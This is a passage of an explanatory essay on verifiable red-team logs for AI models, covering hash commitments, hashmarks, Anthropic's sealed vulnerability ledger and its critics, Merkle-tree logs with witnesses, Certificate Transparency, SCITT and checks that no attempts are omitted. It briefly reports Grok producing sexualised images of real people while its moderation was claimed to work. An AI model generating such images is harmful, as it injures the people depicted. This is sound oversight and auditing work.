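The nonce matters most for short fields with few possible values. The OpenWallet Foundation, which publishes open-source software for such documents, gives the example of an age between 18 and 100. Without a nonce, an attacker could find the age with at most 83 hashes. An outcome in the red-team log has only five possible values, so at most five hashes would reveal it.

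The field's name goes into the hash so that nobody can move a value from one field to another. Otherwise Example Labs could take a sealed "2" from the severity field and present it as the number of tries. Each field also needs its own nonce. If the outcome and the prompt shared one, opening the outcome would reveal the prompt's nonce, and attackers could test their list of ten million guesses against the prompt's hash.

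Two details of the worked entry need adjusting for this scheme. Example Labs plans to release the effort figure only in broad bands, but a commitment to "11 hours" can't be opened as "between 5 and 20 hours", so the firm has to commit to the band as a separate field on the day of the test. The second detail is the severity assessment, which an assessor adds later. If only successful attempts receive one, attackers can infer from a new hash on 28 September that EX-0412 succeeded, even though they can't read the score. Fett and colleagues allow decoy hashes, which hide how many real fields a document has. Example Labs could similarly add a hash to every entry, using decoys for the refusals.

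### Lost and leaked nonces

If every copy of a nonce is lost, nobody can open the commitment or show that a surviving record is the original. Storage limits don't justify losing nonces, since even 198,000 attempts with ten separately sealed fields each would need only about 63 megabytes of them.

A developer that regretted a result might deliberately lose the nonce so that no one could open the commitment. This is one reason for the outside firm to keep its own copy. The log's rules could also remove the incentive by counting any commitment that its owner can't open as a successful attack.

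If a nonce leaks, the commitment is still binding, but it hides no more than a bare hash would. Anyone can work out the outcome in five tries and test suspected prompts, although a long conversation remains hard to guess. Example Labs can't fix this by publishing a new commitment, because attackers will have copies of the old one. Deriving every nonce from a single master key saves storage, but theft of that key exposes the whole log to the same guessing.

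Auditors are another possible source of leaks. An auditor who has opened a record has everything needed to convince others that it is genuine. Larraia and Vaughan suggest combining a different kind of commitment (a Pedersen commitment) with zero-knowledge proofs addressed to chosen verifiers. The owner can then control who can check the link between the data and the public value, even if the data leaks. A confidentiality agreement is probably enough for most red-team logs, but this scheme would be a reasonable precaution for biology records.

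### Hashmarks

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), an early proposal to use hashes in AI testing, describes a public test of what models know about subjects such as bioterrorism. An ordinary benchmark includes an answer key, which in this case would give terrorists useful information. A hashmark contains the questions in plain text but only the hashes of the answers. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

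The protocol also keeps the answers from the person who compiles the test.

1. Several experts write questions and answers in their own fields. Each expert hashes the answers, with the question itself as the salt.
2. The compiler, whom Bricman calls the auditor, sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts hash their answers in the same way and leave blanks where they are unsure.
3. The compiler drops any question with too few answers or with hashes that disagree, and publishes the rest.

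Two hashes match only if the hashed texts are identical, so each question needs an answer with exactly one correct wording, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer must also be hard to guess, because anyone can uncover the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both options.

The weakness is that the salt must be public so that any developer can check an answer, and anyone who can check an answer can also check a guess. The salt stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for all questions, but they can still attack each question separately. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that allow about one hash per minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 chemical names takes a week on one core but only 100 minutes on a hundred cores, so the slow hash delays attackers but doesn't stop them.

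Language models make guessing easier still. A model that rarely gets the answer right on the first try may often get it within a hundred, and the attacker can then use the hashes to find which of the hundred is correct. Bricman accepts that this has some value to a bad actor, but argues that a model that ranks the right answer so high already contains part of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make the attack unattractive, not impossible. That position was fair in 2023 but is weaker now that much better models can draw up the list of guesses.

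Bricman also finds that publishing only the number of correct answers wouldn't help, because an attacker can change one answer, run the test again and see whether the total drops.

Hashmarks also depend on honest reporting, because the protocol would not expose a developer who said a model scored badly when it scored well. Sealing prompts is easier in one respect for a red-team log. The public never needs to test guesses against a sealed prompt, so the nonce can stay secret.

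### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Since May 2026 Anthropic has run a public ledger of sealed entries that open later, probably the largest of its kind. Each entry stands for a security flaw that Claude found in widely used open-source software. The ledger doesn't record attacks on Claude itself, such as jailbreaks, but the practical problem is similar, because a description of an unpatched flaw is dangerous to publish and easy to doubt if nobody can see it.

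Anthropic had tried the idea on a small scale in April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a new, restricted model had found thousands of serious flaws. Over 99% of them still had no patch, so the researchers couldn't describe them. Instead, they published SHA-3 hashes of a selection of reports and exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of notifying the people responsible for the software. They warned in a footnote that such a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

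The ledger uses a fuller format. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a canonical document, meaning that there is only one permitted way to write it: keys in sorted order, no spaces between items, and a fixed text encoding. The document contains

- the finding's identifier, project, title and type of bug;
- the times of creation and discovery;
- the version of the code and the location of the flaw in it;
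- severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm;
- the description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw;
- a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw.

The list does not include a nonce, and an opened entry confirms this. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-3CJT2BP4 · libjxl* (2026) concerns a flaw in an image-file library. Its document has 15 fields, none of them random padding. Six are empty, including the location, the technical details and the steps to reproduce. The one-sentence description largely repeats the title.

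This gap is probably not serious for this ledger. To confirm a guess about a sealed entry, an outsider would need the exact wording of the title and description, the creation time to the second and the eight-character code in the identifier. If the code is random, there are about 2.8 trillion possible codes. For each guess at the wording, a machine computing a billion hashes per second could try them all in 47 minutes if the outsider knew the exact second. If the outsider knew only the day, the search would take almost eight years.

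Still, these obstacles are side effects of fields that serve other purposes. Carlini and colleagues rely on the difficulty of recovering a text from its hash, which holds only if the text is hard to guess. A red-team log that copied the format would be vulnerable to guessing, since the attempt number is public from the start and the prompt may be as short as "fix this code". Adding a nonce to prevent this would make the document 32 bytes longer.

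Anthropic reveals each entry in stages. Before it has told the project's maintainers, the public sees only the hash and a commitment date. Once the report has gone out, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It reveals the project, the type of bug and the full document when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic describes the usual window as 90 days from discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days from the patch. The libjxl entry fits this fairly well. The maintainers released a patch on 30 June, and the reveal date on its card is 17 August, 48 days later. Jailbreaks don't fit such a neat timetable, because a prompt that extracts a dangerous recipe may keep working against other models for years, whereas a patch makes an old software flaw mostly harmless.

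Anthropic never removes a hash, even if the entry was a mistake. It marks an entry as a duplicate if the flaw matches another of its own findings, and as withdrawn if it has retracted the finding or if someone else already knew of the flaw. It also withdraws an entry if it edits the details, because the edited document has a new hash and needs a new entry. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before the reveal, the public sees a struck-through hash with a date and probably never learns what the document said.

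### VulnCheck's comparison of the figures

On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 candidates on the same dashboard, so about one candidate in five had an entry. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw before anyone has sorted it. Many are presumably worthless, so the low share is not a sign of concealment, but it does mean that Anthropic decides which findings to seal after looking at them. A red-team log that worked this way would let its developer leave out bad results.

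The dashboard also lists 5,087 reports to maintainers across 680 projects, and 629 patches. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that review.

Three weeks after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, compared the ledger with Anthropic's other figures. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports only 27 fixed flaws, although the dashboard referred to 88 published advisories. The one catalogued flaw that Anthropic had named in its April announcement was missing, though it was on the dashboard by November. Ten sealed findings had already passed the 90-day deadline.

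Garrity repeated the exercise around the start of September, after Anthropic made a large update. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) sorted the 2,736 entries by status.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

The dashboard listed 421 patched findings, more than twice the ledger's 202. The advisory lists also differed, with 82 entries from the CVE catalogue of known flaws in the main ledger and 70 in Anthropic's separate CVE list. Timing may explain part of the gap in patches, if the dashboard counted a patch immediately while the ledger waited for the disclosure window to close. Outsiders couldn't check this because hashes protect individual documents, not the dashboard totals, which Anthropic had compiled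 separately.

Garrity questions the share of findings that Anthropic reported as real, then 91.4%, because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones. This is weak evidence, since an entry can also be marked withdrawn because someone edited it. But the ledger doesn't show which sealed entries Anthropic withdrew for that reason, so the doubt is hard to resolve.

Garrity's point about dates is stronger. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, so the public couldn't have first seen the details on the listed reveal dates. The libjxl card, for example, gives its reveal as 17 August at 1:03 p.m. Pacific time. If the ledger wasn't updated between the launch and late August, nobody outside could have read the card that afternoon.

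Claude and the maintainers also rated severity differently. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers called 51.3% that. Anthropic's own comparison, reported in November, looks much better, with Claude and the outside firms giving exactly the same rating in 88.0% of 1,868 cases. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see.

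That explanation is plausible, but the 88% also makes Claude look somewhat better than it should, because most of the agreement concerns flaws that both sides rated high. Claude rated 302 flaws critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them. Garrity would like Anthropic to publish the individual scores behind each rating so that readers could see where the difference arises.

The sealed document preserves Claude's rating and the firm's as they stood when Anthropic computed the hash. If the firm changes its mind, the card shows the new rating next to the sealed one. Anthropic can't quietly lower an old rating after a maintainer disagrees, so readers can still compare the original with later judgments, even when the comparison is embarrassing. Hash commitments would protect the first grades in a red-team log in the same way.

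In later corrections, Anthropic moved all dates from Pacific time to UTC and renamed the date "Reported to tracker" as "Discovered or logged", noting that the new date can be earlier. In the update of 2 November, three totals were lower than a month earlier because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates. Garrity had counted two in the entire ledger. Outsiders could not have spotted the others while they were sealed, because two reports of the same flaw in different words have unrelated hashes. A developer could likewise fill a red-team log with thousands of near-identical harmless attempts, and the sealed entries would all look different.

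### What a matching hash proves

When a hash matches, the reader knows that the document has not changed since the hash was published. That would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. But the document may still be wrong. The libjxl hash would match even if the sentence behind it described a flaw that didn't exist. The evidence that the flaw was real comes from the outside firm that confirmed it and the maintainers who patched it.

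A match also doesn't rule out conflicting commitments. Example Labs could seal "refused" under one entry number and "success" under another for the same attempt, then open the one it preferred and withdraw the other. Every check would pass. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but its ledger would not expose it, because an entry withdrawn before its reveal is never opened. A red-team log should let auditors open withdrawn entries too, and an edited entry should point to the one it replaces. Showing that every attempt has exactly one entry requires an additional mechanism.

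At the launch in May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the hashes could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing its content. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* added that the company published each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. Anthropic is more careful in the November dashboard, which states that the commitment date "comes from our records" and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it.

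The correction is honest, and it confirms the point. The libjxl card gives a commitment time of 9 April 2026, 43 days before the ledger existed. Anthropic may well have computed the hash that morning, but the public has only the company's word for it. The date can be proved only if someone outside the company had a copy of the hash by then.

On 23 May, the day after the launch, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described the new ledger on a public security mailing list. In his message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) noted that the ledger had 1,611 entries. If he had also included their hashes, the message would have given every entry an independent date.

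## Publishing the entries in a log that cannot be quietly rewritten

Suppose Example Labs posts its entries on an ordinary web page. The two hashes in EX-0412 fix the contents of the delayed fields and the sealed record, but Example Labs could still change the page itself. It could delete the whole entry after a bad result, or write a new one in December and date it September. It could also show regulators one page and customers another, because a web server can send each visitor something different. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws has the same weakness unless outsiders keep copies.

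Example Labs could hash the whole list every evening and send the hash to several outsiders, who would notice any later edit. But to check one entry, a reader would have to download and rehash the entire list. At a kilobyte per entry, a million entries come to a gigabyte. A Merkle tree cuts the download to less than two kilobytes.

### A tree over eight entries

Suppose the log holds eight entries, EX-0405 to EX-0412. The log software hashes each entry to get *a* to *h*, with *h* belonging to EX-0412. It then hashes these in pairs, so that *gh* is the hash of *g* followed by *h*, and repeats the pairing on the results until one hash, the root, is left.

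```
                  root
             /            \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

Every entry affects the root. If someone changes one word in EX-0407, *c* changes, and so do *cd*, *abcd* and the root. (The usual construction adds a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

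An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. The outside firm already has EX-0412 and the root. The log operator sends it three more hashes, *g*, *ef* and *abcd*, and the firm does the following.

1. Hash EX-0412 to get *h*.
2. Hash *g* with *h* to get *gh*.
3. Hash *ef* with *gh* to get *efgh*.
4. Hash *abcd* with *efgh* and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, EX-0412 is the eighth entry in the tree. To fake a match for an entry that isn't in the tree, the operator would need to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which is infeasible.

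A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the firm saved the root when the log had six entries, so that root was the hash of *abcd* with *ef*. After two more entries, the operator sends the firm *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*.

1. Hash *abcd* with *ef*. The result must equal the old root.
2. Hash *ef* with *gh* to get *efgh*, then *abcd* with *efgh*. The result must equal the new root.

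Both steps use the same *abcd* and *ef*, which together fix the first six entries and their order. If Example Labs had altered EX-0407 in the meantime, the old and new roots would require different values of *abcd*, but the proof contains only one.

Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof grows by one hash, or 32 bytes. The proof has 14 hashes (448 bytes) for a log of 10,000 entries and 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a log of a million. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the 448-byte figure for a log of AI agents' actions. Consistency proofs are about as short.

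### Checkpoints and split views

These proofs are only useful if readers have the right root, so at regular intervals the log operator signs a checkpoint containing the log's name, number of entries and root. Once Example Labs has signed "8 entries, root 5c1f…", it can't deny that this was its log.

Example Labs could, however, sign two such statements. If EX-0409 was an embarrassing attempt, Example Labs could build one tree that contains it and a second tree with a harmless attempt in its place, then always show regulators the first and customers the second. Every inclusion and consistency proof would work for both groups. This is a split-view attack, and the operator has to keep showing each group its own tree forever, because the two trees will never again have the same root.

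If a regulator and a customer compared their checkpoints for eight entries, they would see two different roots, each signed by Example Labs, and could prove the fraud to anyone. But readers rarely compare checkpoints, so witnesses compare them on readers' behalf.

1. The operator sends the witness its new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
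3. If both are valid, the witness countersigns the checkpoint and remembers its size and root.
4. Readers accept a checkpoint only if it has enough countersignatures.

The number of countersignatures readers require determines how many witnesses must be corrupt for a split view to succeed. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three countersignatures. Two conflicting checkpoints need six in all, so at least one witness has to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. One corrupt witness is enough, because the operator can send one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the other two. In general, with $n$ witnesses and $k$ required countersignatures, a split view takes $2k - n$ corrupt witnesses. Requiring four countersignatures raises the number of corrupt witnesses needed from one to three, but the log then stalls whenever two witnesses are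 offline.

Witnesses can also guard against backdating by adding the time to each countersignature. An entry that Example Labs writes in December can't appear under a checkpoint that witnesses countersigned in September. A timestamp authority, which signs any hash it receives together with the current time, provides a second record of the date.

If enough witnesses collude with the operator, they can maintain a split view and sign false times, but they can't erase the checkpoints that readers have saved. A reader who saved a checkpoint in September can ask for a consistency proof in December, and the operator won't be able to supply one if the log has been rewritten. Two readers can still expose a split view by comparing their checkpoints. A timestamp from an unconnected authority also makes it harder to backdate entries.

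Even an honest witness won't detect a false entry, because it checks only that the log has grown. According to transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, readers can rely on an entry they haven't checked as long as someone able to check it eventually will.

### How web certificates work

Certificate Transparency (CT) has used Merkle trees in public for over a decade. A web certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, vouches that an encryption key belongs to a website. In 2011 someone hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. CT was a response to that attack. It is meant to expose false certificates after they are issued, and it cannot stop an authority from issuing them.

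The authority submits each new certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which normally goes into the certificate. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome rejects a certificate that doesn't comply. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

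Authorities take part because of that rejection. A red-team log has nothing like it, since browsers will still load Example-3 if an attempt is missing from the log.

CT also depends more on Google than the theory suggests. Under Google Chrome's rules for logs, Google's own systems continually query each log, including to check that it is append-only and looks the same to everyone. A red-team log would need witnesses to make these checks, unless a similarly influential company volunteered.

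The original design was expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, when the first CT standard came out. According to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt's logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services. Each log covered six months and held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and readers sometimes overloaded the database by trying to download everything.

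Let's Encrypt therefore moved to a newer design, Static CT, and planned to shut down its old logs on 28 February 2026. A Static CT log stores the tree in ordinary files called tiles, each holding 256 hashes or certificates. Completed tiles never change, so any web host can serve them cheaply, and the reader's software assembles the proofs. Tuscolo, the first such log, costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher that covers internet security. DeBlasio (2025) reported for the Chrome team in *Discussion* that Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators by November 2025.

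Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) goes a step further. It describes a scheme in which an authority puts a batch of certificates into a tree and signs only the top. The browser receives what is essentially an inclusion proof, so a certificate cannot exist outside the tree. Google plans to start public use in early 2027. Red-teaming could borrow the idea if developers and customers agreed to count a test result only when it came with an inclusion proof.

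### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public CT logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months.

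Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. Fina revoked others within minutes, but one from May 2025 stayed valid for over three months. Three of the twelve were still valid on 1 September 2025, when somebody raised the matter on the forum Hacker News. Two reports through Cloudflare's bug programme failed to reach the right team, which learned of the problem on 3 September from a message to a public mailing list. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next morning.

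Fina said its staff had typed the wrong address while testing. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To do so, an attacker would have had to intercept traffic from a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not.

Cloudflare runs CT logs and sells a service that alerts customers to wrongly issued certificates, but it lists three failures of its own. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, it had too little filtering to cope with the number of legitimate certificates, and because of the resulting noise, it had not switched on alerts for all its domains. It was also partly luck that the certificates were logged, since most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't check for CT timestamps and Fina could have skipped the logs without anyone noticing.

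The case is discouraging for a red-team log. Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered, so it could easily have recognised a wrong one. An ordinary reader of EX-0412 sees only a week, a broad category and two hashes, and can't tell whether any of it is true. The outside firm can, so it should run a daily program that downloads every entry carrying its key, T-2, and compares it with the firm's own records. Fewer than a thousand entries a week would be far easier to keep up with than Cloudflare's large volume of certificates.

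### What a developer could use now

Example Labs wouldn't have to invent much, because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a general design for such logs as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The design comes from the IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) treats CT as a special case and logs signed statements about anything, instead of certificates. EX-0412 would go through it like this.

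1. The outside firm puts the public fields of EX-0412 into a statement and signs it. The header names the firm as issuer and EX-0412 as subject. If a statement is too sensitive to send, the firm can sign a hash of it instead.
2. The firm sends this *signed statement* to a *transparency service*, the standard's term for a log and its operator. The service checks the signature and its own admission rules, such as a list of approved testers. These rules must themselves be in the log, so that an auditor can see which ones applied on the day.
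3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. The firm attaches the receipt to the statement. Anyone who trusts the service's key can now check both offline.

One example receipt in the standard is for the last entry in a log of eight and contains three hashes, like the proof for EX-0412 above. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a registered statement can be false, that an issuer can register some statements and hold back others, and that the order in the log may differ from the order of signing.

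RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. Its companion document, which defines how software communicates with a transparency service, was with the editors for publication in late November 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The page also lists 39 related drafts, about half of them on AI systems or agents, including one on recording an AI's refusals. Anyone can submit a draft, and most of these have no formal standing yet. Example Labs could build on the RFC 9943 architecture today, but it would have to choose its own format for red-team entries and perhaps change it later.

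Rekor, Sigstore's public log of software signatures, is a working service that accepts hashes and signatures from anyone. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a redesign that uses tiles, as Static CT does. A user uploads a signed hash, waits a few seconds, and gets back an inclusion proof to keep. Rekor no longer supplies timestamps, so the user gets one from a separate authority. Sigstore also starts a new log periodically and freezes the old one, so software should not rely on a fixed address.

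Rekor isn't ideal as the only place to keep red-team entries. It stores only an entry's hash, so Example Labs still has to publish the text elsewhere. Rekor v2 also has no search index, so a reader who wants all of Example Labs' entries has to run a monitoring program over a log full of other people's software signatures. It might be better to keep the entries in a separate log and upload each day's checkpoint to Rekor.

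The weakest part is the supply of witnesses. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, Rekor's software added support for them in version 2.0.1. In April 2026 Google was running witnesses for development and staging, the last stage before full service, but was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks, a small independent operator, lists a testing witness and a staging witness in *Certificate Transparency*. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says nobody will be woken at night to deal with a failure. All three operators accept logs through a shared list, and a new log's operator can ask to have it added.

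Five witnesses run by one company protect against collusion no better than one witness does. transparency.dev makes this point about ArmoredWitness, an earlier network that had a single Google team behind it. Example Labs could probably find three independent witnesses today, but it should expect outages and not require all three to sign every checkpoint.

### Developer, third party or blockchain

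People often propose keeping records like these on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. A blockchain protects well against split views because its participants already agree on one history. The table compares it with two ordinary logs.

| | Developer runs the log | Third party runs the log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little storage, some staff time | A fee or a donated service | A fee for every transaction |
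| Trust | Witnesses prevent split views; the developer can still refuse an entry | Witnesses are still necessary; testers can submit entries directly | No single operator; most of the network has to stay honest |
| Leakage | Witnesses see only the log's size and root | The operator sees each submission and its exact time | Everyone sees each record at once, and nobody can remove it |

Storage costs hardly matter, because even a large red-team log would be a tiny fraction of the size of one CT log. Blockchain fees might matter if every attempt needed its own transaction, but Example Labs could record one root hash a day, which would take 365 transactions a year. One draft in the IETF's list uses Bitcoin for timestamps.

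In practice, the first two columns differ in who can keep an entry out. If Example Labs runs the only log, the outside firm has to ask the lab to accept a record of the lab's own failure. With a third party's log, the firm submits the statement itself and Example Labs finds out afterwards. SCITT also allows the firm to register the same statement with several services.

Timing can leak information under any of these arrangements. If entries appear within minutes, an attacker can see that testers suddenly made 300 attempts one night, perhaps because one had just worked. Adding entries to the public log once a day is safer. The witnesses still see the total grow, but not when each attempt took place. Birkholz and colleagues mention a similar risk, that someone could work out from a log's metadata when a company built and signed its software.

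The most sensible arrangement is probably for Example Labs or a contractor to run a simple log, with at least three independent witnesses countersigning its checkpoints. The outside firm would have the right to submit entries directly, and a copy of each day's root would go to Rekor or a blockchain.

### Crashes, stolen keys and mistakes

A log server may confirm to the outside firm that it has received EX-0412, then crash before writing the entry to disk, leaving the firm to believe that a lost entry is safe. The server can prevent this by waiting for the disk write before it replies. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much this slows a logger on a laptop-class processor. A logger that replied before the data was safely on disk handled about 27,000 requests a second, while one that waited handled about 242 and typically took 16 milliseconds to reply.

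That slowdown could be serious for a busy AI service, but it doesn't matter for red-teaming. At 242 entries a second, the slower logger would record all 198,000 of Anthropic's January attempts in 14 minutes, so the server should always wait. Beshane's logger also stops if a write fails, because skipping a number would leave a gap that someone would have to explain. If a tester sends the same request twice, the logger returns the original receipt instead of adding a second entry.

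Older CT logs immediately returned a timestamp that served as a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. Aas writes that important logs missed this deadline several times, and browsers can stop trusting a log that does. Static CT and Rekor v2 add the entry before they reply. A red-team log should do the same, so that the firm receives proof of inclusion instead of a promise.

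Restoring a backup is more awkward. If the server fails on Thursday and Example Labs restores Wednesday's copy, the log will be missing Thursday's entries, which the last checkpoint the witnesses signed covers. The witnesses will refuse any new checkpoint that leaves those entries out. Example Labs has to recover them, byte for byte and in the original order, from the testers or other readers. If it can't, it has to close the log and start another.

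The consequences of key theft depend on whose key is stolen. A thief with the outside firm's key, T-2, can sign false entries in the firm's name. The firm should report the theft in the log and switch to a new key. Entries the witnesses covered before the theft remain credible, because the thief can't insert anything behind an old checkpoint. Without the log, all the firm's signatures would be in doubt, because a thief could backdate a forgery. If the firm doesn't know when the theft happened, a cautious cut-off is the last day it compared all entries under T-2 with its own records.

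A thief who has the log's key can sign false checkpoints but can't get honest witnesses to countersign a rewritten log. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a service whose key was stolen can return the log to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. But witnesses can't tell a log that has lost entries this way from one that has been attacked, so it seems better to freeze the old log at its last good checkpoint and copy that checkpoint into the first entry of a new log.

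Somebody will eventually paste a dangerous prompt or a stranger's home address into a public field. The tree contains only hashes, so the operator can take down the text and keep its hash, and all other entries will still pass their checks. The removed entry leaves a visible gap, and an auditor with a private copy can confirm what it said. However, anyone who downloaded the text still has it, and someone who has all of the entry except the removed words can test guesses against the hash.

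Keeping the text out in the first place is much easier. Every public field in EX-0412 could be a number, a date, a hash or a choice from a fixed list, rather than free text. The log server can reject anything else before adding it to the tree. On a blockchain this check is essential, because nobody could remove the text afterwards.

Ordinary errors are simpler to correct. If the outside firm decides in October that EX-0412 was a full success rather than a partial one, it adds a new entry with the same subject, a pointer to the old entry, a commitment to the new grade and a reason. The old entry stays in the log. In SCITT, a later statement supersedes an earlier one only if the issuer and the subject are the same, so the subject should be EX-0412 rather than M-07, which hundreds of attempts share. The same rule prevents Example Labs from overruling the firm's grade. If it disagrees, it can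 add its own statement, and readers will see both.

Occasionally a log cannot be corrected. In September 2025 a software bug put wrong data into two places in Halloumi, a CT log that IPng Networks had launched about two weeks earlier. In an ordinary database, an administrator would have fixed the two rows out of more than four million. IPng instead retired that part of the log and started a replacement.

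## Showing that no attempts were left out

Suppose the outside firm gets the bread recipe out of Example-3 and nobody logs the attempt. Every inclusion proof still works, the witnesses still countersign, and readers see no gap. Example Labs would most like to omit successful attempts like this one, and omitting an attempt is easier than lying about it. An auditor might catch a false grade, but an omitted attempt leaves no entry to check.

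A log is complete if every attempt within a stated scope has an entry.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Some of the best evidence on this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. They scraped about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

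The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they could only infer that Meta published its best one. To measure what a company could gain this way, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

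The 17-point gap between the identical copies was luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about two standard deviations too high, or 20 points, which is enough to overtake several competitors with no improvement at all. (The study's own simulations give conflicting figures for the gain, roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another, so the live experiment is the safer evidence. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta.)

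Selection would affect red-team results in the same way. If attacks on Example-3 succeed 10% of the time and Example Labs runs the same 250-attempt test 27 times, the lowest success rate among those runs would typically be about 6%.

Singh and colleagues could count the variants only because Meta tested them on somebody else's website. If Meta had run the same tests on its own servers, outsiders would have had nothing to scrape. Developers do much of their red-teaming on their own servers. The researchers want the site to ban withdrawing scores and to publish every result, including those of private variants. A red-team log could adopt the same rule, but someone would have to know that the results existed to enforce it.

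### Logging the attempt before the answer

The IETF draft on recording an AI's refusals is a partial remedy. Its author is Tokachi Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, which also publishes a longer specification, CAP-SRP (Content/Creative AI Profile – Safe Refusal Provenance). Both respond to events in January 2026, when xAI's Grok produced millions of images, many of them sexualised pictures of real people. xAI maintained that its moderation worked, but outsiders could not check this.

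Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, sets out the following procedure.

1. When a request arrives, the AI system logs an *attempt* before any safety check begins.
2. The system decides what to do with the request.
3. It logs exactly one outcome (denied, generated or error) that points back to the attempt.

The totals must then balance:

$$\text{attempts} = \text{denied} + \text{generated} + \text{errors}$$

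In a red-team log, each attempt would get an opening entry before the first prompt and a closing entry with a commitment to the outcome. The public could match opening entries to closing entries immediately and check the totals for each outcome after the 90-day delay.

Suppose the outside firm opens 250 attempts, EX-0301 to EX-0550, and the outcomes look like this.

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
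| Refused | 171 |
| Blocked | 58 |
| Partial success | 7 |
| Success | 5 |
| Error | 5 |
| **Total** | **246** |

By matching the numbers, an auditor finds that four attempts (EX-0437, EX-0438, EX-0502 and EX-0519) have opening entries but no closing entries, so their outcomes are missing. A server may have crashed, or someone may have withheld results they disliked. If all four were successes, the share of full or partial successes would rise from 4.9% (12 of 246) to 6.4% (16 of 250).

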